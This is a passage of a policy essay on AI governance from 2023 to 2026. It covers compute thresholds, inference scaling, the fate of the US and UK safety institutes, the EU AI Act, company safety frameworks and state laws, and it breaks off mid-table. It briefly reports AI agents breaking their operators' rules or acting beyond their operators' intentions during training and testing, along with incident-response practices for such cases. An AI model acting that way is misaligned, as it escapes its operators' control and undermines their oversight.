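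Soon after o3, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the consequences depend largely on where companies spend the extra computation. If they spend it mainly on answering customers, it would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. It would also make open weights somewhat less important, since anyone who downloads a model must still pay for the computing power to get the best out of it.

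Companies can also use the extra computation inside the laboratory. They let a model work on problems at great length, then train the next model to produce equally good answers with less effort, and repeat the process. Ord finds the effects of this harder to predict. They could range from making large training runs attractive again to a form of self-improvement. A regulator could count this computation as training only if the rule's definition of training covers it.

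By October 2025 Ord had softened his language, writing in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that spending more computation on answers could "potentially undermine" the thresholds. The milder wording seems right, because reasoning amplifies an underlying model's ability, and a better underlying model still usually takes more training compute. A threshold can still roughly identify which developers deserve attention, but it is a poor guide to what a particular model can do.

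The best reason not to exaggerate the problem is that o3 was expensive to run. ARC Prize later estimated that its stronger setting cost $4,560 per puzzle, whereas a person would solve one for about $5. Ord made a similar comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours, adding that his ten-year-old child could solve the puzzle. While high performance is that expensive, few people can afford to misuse it on a large scale. But this protection does not last long. Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 98 percent on the same kind of puzzle, at a cost of $0.52 each.

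Inference compute also complicates the tests that governments had set up. If a model does better when users spend more on it, testers must decide how much to spend, and a criminal group or a foreign government could spend more than they do. In the American cybersecurity test, o1 solved 35 percent of the challenges on an average attempt, and 45 percent when testers counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. US AISI and UK AISI spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and acknowledged that their results might therefore understate the models' abilities.

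A law could partly address this by requiring developers to test models at a stated level of spending, and to test them again when running them becomes much cheaper. Another partial remedy is already in the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission assign a model to the stricter tier even if its training compute is below the threshold. Researchers were still looking for better options in 2026. Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* proposed three reforms to rules centred on training, and *Beyond Training*, published that September, classified ways of governing inference by feasibility.

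## Which of the 2023 measures lasted?

Most of the measures that governments created, enlarged or brought forward in response to ChatGPT and GPT-4 still existed in some form in late 2026. President Biden's executive order did not, and its end removed the only federal requirement for American developers to report on their frontier models. Most of the remaining measures had changed. Governments renamed both safety institutes, and the later summits gave less attention to safety.

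In the table, "changed" means the same body or text continued on different terms, and "replaced" means something new took over its task.

| Measure | Late 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Ended | Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| US reports from frontier developers | Ended | The duty lapsed with the order |
| US rules for agencies' own use of AI | Replaced | New memos of April 2025 kept most of the safeguards |
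| US AI Safety Institute | Changed | It got two new names and a remit centred on security and competition |
| White House commitments | Replaced | Companies signed a new voluntary accord in September 2026 |
| US Senate forums and licensing plan | Ended | Congress passed no general AI law |
| British AI safety institute | Changed | It got a new name, a narrower remit and more money |
| International summits | Changed | They continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with less about safety |
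| International scientific report | Kept | The second full edition came out in February 2026 |
| Company safety frameworks | Changed | Companies still publish them, but Anthropic removed its pledge to pause |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Kept | They have applied since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Chinese measures on generative AI | Kept | They are still "interim", and regulators have added labelling rules |
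| Italian order against OpenAI | Ended | ChatGPT returned in April 2023, and a court annulled the later fine |

### What remained of Biden's order

Three days after revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to suspend, revise or rescind anything done under the old order that conflicted with his aim of American dominance in AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) notes that the revocation cancelled Biden's order but did not address what agencies had already done under it. Whether each part survived therefore depended on whether it had some other basis.

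AI developers no longer had to report their training runs and test results to the government after the 2023 executive order was revoked, because the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule but never finished it. The Defense Production Act, the law on which the requirement was based, did not change, so a later president could demand such reports again.

Biden's rules on how agencies use AI fared much better. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the two memos that set out these rules with new ones, but agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers. At least 57 had done so by July 2024. For uses with serious effects on people's rights or safety, they still had to test a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and allow for human intervention. They could still exempt a system from some of these requirements, but now had to disclose each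 exemption publicly.

The new memos merged Biden's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into a single "high-impact" category. Their list of examples no longer included election infrastructure or copying a person's likeness without consent. The memos also directed agencies to favour American AI and barred suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent.

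Brookings found the continuity between the memos more striking than the differences, which is a fair reading of the texts. The continuity is less surprising because Trump himself had signed an order on trustworthy AI in government in 2020. But the new memos also moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April 2026, which gave agencies 16 more months to run systems without the full safeguards.

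### The American institute's two new names

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute had never had the power to impose standards, but in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

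CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its new tasks were to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The list of tasks did not include the discrimination guidance that Kamala Harris had wanted from the institute in 2023.

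Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the focus on evaluating models and finding vulnerabilities, and asked Congress to give CAISI enough money and authority. Carvao (2025) called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Both descriptions fit the statement, because the institute still tested dangerous capabilities but now also had to promote the industry it tested.

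The second renaming changed very little. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its functions in nearly the same words as in June 2025.

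Its resources are a more serious problem. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report published by ABC News, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since been acting director. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that this would politicise the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring more influence and money.

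The same report said that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The first claim seems too sweeping. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October the centre published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. The centre wrote them with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency. That month the company Scale AI also published a chemistry test it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* dates the partnership to February 2025, so the work had continued through both renamings. The complaint is stronger if it concerns the centre's reports on how safely particular models behaved.

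One of the ten practices is to notify the government after an incident. Under Biden's order, the government could require developers to provide information about their models, but now it could only recommend that they do so.

### Review before release, without a duty

Trump returned to the question of dangerous models on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. He had pulled back from a similar draft on 21 May because he feared it would harm American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) described the order as a shift from the administration's hands-off approach.

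Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director first decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of what they can do in cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order sets no minimum period and states that nothing in the section on this process authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

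Biden used training compute to decide which models to watch, whereas Trump's order uses their performance in tests. Trump's approach would cover a reasoning model that is dangerous despite modest training compute, but only if the danger lies in cyberattacks. The ability to help someone make a pathogen would not be enough for a model to qualify.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that CAISI's pre-release testing had begun under Biden, and expected the new process to draw on the centre's expertise. But the order does not mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and requires them only to consult the Commerce Department through NIST. The testing that Biden's officials had started was thus expanding, but mostly under other agencies.

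### Britain and the summits

In February 2025 France hosted the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry and that worrying about safety would not win the future. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

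Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or free speech. Bias had been a small part of the institute's work, but the announcement ended hopes that it might expand to cover the present harms stressed by critics of Bletchley.

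India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Britain had called its summit the AI Safety Summit, and France had called its the AI Action Summit. India gave much more attention to economic development and access to AI. That drew in countries with no frontier developers, but it left less time for the risks of frontier AI, which had brought governments to Bletchley. The scientific report stayed closer to its original purpose than the summits did, perhaps because Yoshua Bengio's group could keep writing it whatever each host wanted to discuss.

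The British institute also survived a change of government. Sunak's Conservatives lost power to Labour in July 2024, and by late 2026 another Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in office. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, the AI minister cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He also named the institute among the organisations that had reported AI agents acting beyond their operators' intentions that summer.

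In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The trade association techUK had asked for more funding on the industry's behalf, according to its *Budget Bytes*, and called the institute one of Britain's most credible contributions to international work on AI.

The institute still had no power to stop a release. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but Narayan's statement did not announce a bill to introduce them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. It was also still part of a government department. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote as directors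 of a research organisation within the technology ministry. A future minister could close the institute without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

### Europe kept the late additions and delayed the original core

The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the European Commission had published a code of practice that developers can sign to help show they comply. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all of these developers, and one on safety and security for developers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show their compliance in other ways.

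Enforcement of these rules has barely begun. For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone under them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, run its own tests on a model, order changes, restrict a model's sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

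The older part of the law, on high-risk uses, was delayed. Its duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit, but the technical standards for complying with them were late. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, postponed the duties to December 2027, according to The National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, it postponed them to August 2028.

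The EU started to enforce the chapters it had added because of ChatGPT while delaying the high-risk rules it had proposed in 2021. The rules on models were easier to start, despite critics' objection that they did not fit a law about uses. One reason is that they covered a few large developers, whereas the high-risk rules covered many thousands of employers, banks and manufacturers.

### Company frameworks

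In 2024, sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish safety policies. The next year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. No law had yet required any of these policies.

Anthropic weakened its policy in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development of a model if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor and Transformer reported. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would do little good if less careful companies carried on. Many people had made the same reasonable objection to the pause letter. But the change means that the pledge no longer applies in a close race, when a company is under the most pressure to take risks. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish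 a roadmap for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

The White House commitments of 2023 faded more quietly. The companies had said these would stay in effect until regulations covered the same issues, and no federal regulation did. Biden's officials had not said in 2023 how they would monitor the companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump announced a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies, which promised internal controls and outside auditors. He asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

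### Federal ideas that returned as state law

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, turned part of the voluntary system into law. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The fine for a breach can reach $1 million.

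SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed a year earlier. It doesn't require developers to withhold a dangerous model or prepare a way to shut one down. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order, and applies its heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the text closer to California's. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois added its own law, SB 315, in 2026. Across these bills, disclosure requirements were far easier to enact than any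 power to stop a release.

Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The law would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators first postponed it, and xAI and the US Justice Department then sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

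### Attempts to override the states

Opponents of these laws tried to get the federal government to override them, a step called preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) record most of the attempts.

| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
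|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from those with "onerous" laws | No court ruling on the state laws |
| March 2026 | A White House plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law |
| June 2026 | A House draft with a three-year override | Its sponsors introduced a different bill in July |
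| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat some state laws as already overridden | The commission asked for comments |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would stop states adding certain duties on developers | One of its two sponsors was rewriting it |

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the federal government has to persuade a court that it conflicts with federal law, which is difficult when Congress has not passed a general law on AI. Legal pressure can still matter, since Colorado changed its law while being sued.

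Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. It uses the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand, so that federal law would set a minimum. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed and that she might proceed without him. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, which improved her chances from January 2027.

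The trade group CCIA and other industry representatives argue that fifty sets of rules would burden smaller companies most. The burden is real for firms that sell AI products nationwide, but the argument is much weaker for duties that apply only to developers with $500 million in revenue. State legislators worry more about losing the ability to respond. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said in a debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

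### Four explanations for survival

Legal form partly explains which measures lasted. A president can cancel an order in a day, whereas the EU needed a new law to postpone its old one. This difference explains very well why the American reporting duty ended, and why the EU's duties on models survived long enough for the Commission to enforce them. The clearest counterexample is Colorado's law, a statute that gave way before it had applied. Another is the British institute, which has outlasted two prime ministers with no law behind it. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to give the institute's American counterpart a firmer basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

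Party ownership did not consistently determine which measures lasted. Biden's order was almost certain to be revoked because it had become a Democratic symbol and Trump had campaigned against it. But Labour kept an institute founded by a Conservative, and Trump's budget office kept most of Biden's safeguards for agencies. Republican support also did not protect Fiefia's bill in Utah, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a Republican-led state House committee without dissent, but the Republican White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader. The bill then died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

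**Usefulness to officials.** Governments tend to keep what their own staff rely on. Ministers in London used the institute's tests to explain AI to Parliament, and the US government still wanted someone to examine Chinese models. Agencies also needed a procedure for buying and checking AI under any president. But the reports from frontier developers would have been useful too, particularly to an administration worried about cyberattacks, and Trump let them lapse. Sixteen months later he had to ask companies to provide access voluntarily. The American centre, though useful, still has no permanent director, and its budget is much smaller than the British institute's.

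Industry support may explain which measures lasted. Voluntary testing lasted in both the United States and Britain. OpenAI asked American policymakers for more money for CAISI, much as techUK did for the British institute. Companies liked the reporting duty and the Colorado law much less, and both are gone. The EU's rules on general-purpose models count against this explanation. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to suspend the AI Act's main duties for two years. The Commission refused, and the rules on models started on time. American states have also passed new laws over the industry's objections. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

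Legal form and industry support together fit the record best. Measures without a statute usually lasted only if companies cooperated, and those that companies opposed usually needed both a statute and legislators willing to defend it. There are too few cases to test this properly, and the explanations overlap. A measure that requires little of companies also gives the opposing party less reason to end it, so the British institute's survival could reflect cross-party support, industry support or its lack of power.

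## Were the policies well calibrated or merely reactive?

How long a policy lasted is a poor measure of its calibration, because a policy that never fitted its problem can survive, and a new president can end a well-designed one out of dislike for his predecessor. Judged on what officials knew when they acted, the best-calibrated responses were the safety institutes and the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order, which mainly gathered information. The proposed pause was too vague to apply, and the US government's chip decisions after DeepSeek contradicted one another. The EU's rules on general-purpose models did better, partly because officials can adjust them.

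### Doing too much and doing too little

In *Policy overreaction* (2012), Maor calls a policy an overreaction if it imposes costs without offsetting benefits. He drew on the finding that many people trust their intuitions too much, and thought overconfident officials may act too strongly or too soon after good events as well as bad ones. The concept can therefore be applied to the response to a successful product launch such as ChatGPT's. In *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (2014), he defines underreaction as a slow or insufficient response to increased risk or opportunity, or no response at all.

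In *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, Maor accepts that a policy's costs and benefits may be real or only perceived, so whether it is an overreaction is partly a matter of interpretation. This makes the AI policies of 2023 hard to judge, because the main benefit of several proposals would have been preventing a disaster.

Governments sometimes choose a disproportionate response on purpose. In *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis*, Maor gives the example of the 2008 banking crisis, when Congress made $700 billion available, later cut to $475 billion, although the banks' assets were hard to value. *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (2021) links such choices to leaders' vulnerability to voters. Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak both expected to face voters by January 2025. But Maor sets a high standard for proving that a disproportionate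 response was deliberate, including evidence that policymakers themselves saw the option as disproportionate and debated it carefully. Participants' accounts of 2023 describe leaders in a hurry and do not meet that standard.

*Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* (Meyer, 2016) separates three mistakes a government can make: misjudging how likely or severe a threat is, responding on the wrong scale, and acting at the wrong time. In the 2009 swine flu outbreak, the World Health Organization correctly predicted that the virus would spread but was slow to recognise that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu, so many countries overreacted. Meyer also distinguishes mistakes that people could have avoided with what they knew at the time from those that became visible only afterwards.

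Meyer uses six pilot cases to suggest three common causes of both kinds of error: institutions learn the wrong lesson from an earlier incident, they concentrate on a single type of threat, or the people involved already strongly prefer one outcome. All three have parallels in AI policy. American senators treated chatbots as a second chance to regulate social media, China's internet regulator treated them as publishers, and most people who drew a lesson from DeepSeek's R1 had wanted the same policy before its release.

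### The dilemma of control

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling quote his account in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. A government can control a new technology fairly easily, but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become clear only once people use it widely.

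Collingridge advised governments facing this dilemma to favour decisions they could easily correct, keep several technical options open, and make systems less sensitive to error. A duty to file reports fits this advice well because a government can drop it in a day, whereas a ban that drives an industry abroad is much harder to undo.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding strong evidence before any regulation is risky. Such demands helped delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They propose that the first rules for AI should help people find, study and debate its risks. This eases Collingridge's dilemma without removing it. A government can learn about the risks while AI is still easy to control, but somebody must still be willing to act on what it learns.

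### Four tests

The following tests apply these ideas to the responses of 2023 to 2025.

- The target is right if the measure acts on whatever would cause the harm.
- The strength is proportionate if the burden matches how likely and how severe the harm seemed at the time.
- The timing is useful if officials know enough to aim the measure and can still affect the outcome.
- Revision is easy if officials can adjust the measure when the evidence changes, without starting again.

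EU law already requires something similar. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that measures must be suitable, necessary and balanced. This principle binds the regulators who enforce the AI Act, but they keep some discretion over complex assessments that a court could not do better in hindsight. The same allowance seems fair here, so this section judges each policy separately on what officials knew and on what followed.

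An executive order is easy to cancel, but this is not the kind of correction Collingridge had in mind, because a new president can do it without looking at any evidence about whether the order worked.

### A worked example: compute thresholds

Both the EU and the United States used training compute to decide which developers had extra duties. For an ordinary language model, a good approximation is:

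training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token of text, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the computer performs about four more to work out how to adjust it. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so only those count. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

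The result is consistent with the 2,664,000 chip hours DeepSeek reported. It implies that each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of an H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is plausible for a large training run.

| Model | Training compute | Compared with the EU threshold (10<sup>25</sup>) | Compared with the US threshold (10<sup>26</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|
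| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | One third | One thirtieth |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Twice | One fifth |
| Grok 4, from xAI (July 2025) | About 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 50 times | Five times |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates and could be well off. Even so, DeepSeek seems to have used about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute to build a better model 21 months later. The method also matters, since counting all 671 billion of V3's parameters would give 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

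In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for using training compute to regulate AI. More training compute generally makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage. A company can estimate the amount before training starts, and a cloud provider can help check it without learning the company's secrets. Because compute costs money, a threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler propose it as a first filter, which regulators would use to decide whom to ask for information and tests. The test results, not the amount of compute, should then determine most of the precautions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as serving different purposes.

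The computer scientist Sara Hooker is much less impressed by fixed thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. Developers can also find ways to stay below a threshold. *Beyond Training* lists four that other researchers identified: refining a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an already trained model, and using more computation on each answer.

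Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misrepresents how the American and European rules use their thresholds, and that training becomes more efficient only gradually. They are right about the rules, which mostly used the thresholds to trigger reporting and testing. V3 casts some doubt on their second point, because it came out only a year after EU negotiators had agreed on their threshold, and its training compute was well below it.

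A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, report that about 30 public models were above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in April 2025. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, with a 90 percent range of 103 to 306. The EU would not regulate all of these, since some will never be on sale there, but its threshold will cover more and more unremarkable models while missing some efficient ones. Moving the threshold in either direction would reduce one of these errors and increase the other.

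Kumar and Manning also examine a moving threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, a manageable number for a regulator, but it would not have covered V3. The largest model of 2023 in their data, Google's Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, which would already have put the threshold at 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, above V3's training compute.

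Ord has a better idea for such cases, which is to add a second, much lower threshold, perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for models trained to benefit from extra computation when they answer. R1 would have exceeded it, but so would models from many more developers, including some with modest budgets.

A compute threshold was a sensible first filter given what officials knew in 2023, and it is hard to name a better measure that can be applied before a model is finished. Later events suggest that officials should have planned to revise the threshold often. According to *Beyond Training*, the EU's threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations in September 2026.

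### How five responses did

| Response | Target | Strength | Timing | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed pause | The next generation of models, with no definition | Heavy for a few companies | Early | It would end by itself, but with no fixed date |
| US reporting duty | Very large training runs | Light | Before the first known models reached the threshold | Officials could change the threshold, and a president could cancel everything |
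| Safety institutes | Governments' lack of knowledge | Light | Early enough to build expertise | Easy |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Capable models, with compute as a first filter | Moderate | Agreed in 2023, with fines possible from 2026 | The Commission can change the threshold, but the law itself is slow to change |
| US chip decisions after DeepSeek | China's access to computing power | Inconsistent | After DeepSeek already had its chips | Too easy |

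The people who proposed a six-month pause in March 2023 reasonably worried that much larger and less predictable models would arrive within a year. Matt Clifford, who helped to organise the Bletchley summit, expected the same. A short delay to write safety rules was not absurd on that evidence, but the proposal was poorly designed because the Future of Life Institute did not define which models it covered or name a government power that could enforce it. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, so the pause would probably have made little difference to safety unless companies had used the time well, though nobody could have known that when it was proposed.

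The reporting duty in Biden's order passes all four tests, judged on the evidence available in October 2023. It covered the largest training runs, placed little burden on each company, and let officials change the threshold. It proved less useful in practice because Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, just as companies were releasing the first models it was meant for. Kumar and Manning count two public models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in April 2025. The duty would also have missed R1, though no rule for American companies would have revealed much about a laboratory in Hangzhou.

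The safety institutes fit Casper and colleagues' advice to begin by gathering evidence. In 2023 governments knew much less than the companies about frontier models, and hiring people to test them was a cheap way to learn. Someone who took the Bletchley Declaration's warning of "catastrophic" harm literally could still call this an underreaction, because the institutes could not stop a model's release. That criticism was fairly weak in 2023, when the evidence for such harm was mostly theoretical, but it becomes stronger as the evidence grows. An institute that cannot block releases may be a proportionate response at first and inadequate three years later.

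The EU's negotiators targeted roughly the right companies, and their demands were moderate given how little anyone knew. The Commission can adjust which models the upper tier covers, which is the kind of correction Collingridge recommended. The long delay before enforcement is harder to judge, because it gave developers time to prepare but models changed a great deal in the meantime. *Beyond Training* also points to exceptions for models that companies use only internally, a gap that seemed minor in 2023 but now looks more significant.

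The American chip decisions had a clear target, and R1 gave officials a good reason to reconsider the H20. But the administration restricted that chip in April 2025, and by December it was willing to allow sales of the far more powerful H200. The two decisions can't both have been proportionate to the same danger. The administration could answer that its aim had changed from denying China chips to keeping Chinese developers dependent on American ones. That would explain the reversal as a change of goal rather than a response to new evidence.

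Officials also had warning that chip controls weaken over time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that better hardware and software would keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability. Given that prediction, scheduled reviews of the limits would have made more sense than six decisions tied to trade talks, lobbying and alarm.

### Did safety advocates act too early?

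Leicht thinks that people worried about frontier AI misjudged the opportunity for regulation that ChatGPT created, which came before models could do the most serious kinds of harm. To win strict rules anyway, advocates had to describe future dangers vividly, and officials tended to remember the worst scenarios without the qualifications. Some came to believe that AI-made pathogens were a more urgent threat than the evidence supported. When later studies suggested that the current risk was limited, the advocates lost credibility.

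Such rules also burden companies with paperwork at once, while voters cannot see a disaster that a rule prevented. Leicht also argues that advocates' alliances created political problems for them. In Brussels they had to defend the whole AI Act to save the part on general-purpose models, and in California support from an actors' union made it easier to portray SB 1047 as an attempt to slow AI down. Their opponents got to know one another and learned which arguments worked. Leicht would have used the first window to build and protect the institutes, so that their recommendations would carry weight when the next one opened.

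Leicht wrote in December 2024, and events since then have only partly supported him. Biden's order was as fragile as he feared. But California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on frontier developers within two years, so the opposition that SB 1047 provoked was not decisive. The institutes were also less secure than his argument requires, since the American one got a new mission and remains short of money.

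One reply to Leicht is that advocates must do the work before the crisis. The people who succeeded in Kingdon's account had drafts ready, and legislators in 2025 could start from the text, sponsors and arguments left over from SB 1047. If advocates had saved their effort for later, they would have had less to offer. Leicht would agree that preparation matters, since building an institute is also preparation. The dispute is over whether a failed bill is useful preparation or wasted effort, and the later state laws suggest that it can be useful, at least for passing a milder version.

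Another reply is that waiting makes sense only if danger grows gradually, with moderate harms before catastrophic ones. Leicht accepts that his argument is less persuasive if AI abilities improve suddenly. He also says that people who believed 2023 was their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how AI will develop, which cannot be settled by studying politics.

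Some campaigners for a pause add that people would recognise an AI disaster as a warning only if they already had some understanding of the risk. If an AI system caused deaths in several hospitals, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and the public might have lost interest by the time investigators found the cause. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help could be even harder to trace. The public might also respond to an AI-assisted attack by demanding more AI for defence.

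Others doubt that a disaster is necessary, because governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. But those governments responded by racing to build the weapons, and the disarmament plans that followed the war failed. Leaders may take a technology very seriously and still not want to limit it.

### What earlier disasters led to

| Event | International response | Conditions at the time |
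|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | No treaty, but voluntary safety reviews | Almost no harm outside the plant, and a problem the US could fix alone |
| Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A UN body already working on it, and chemical companies with substitutes in prospect |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | Fallout across Europe, a clear source, and an existing nuclear agency |
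| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | Non-binding action plan | The same official severity rating as Chernobyl |
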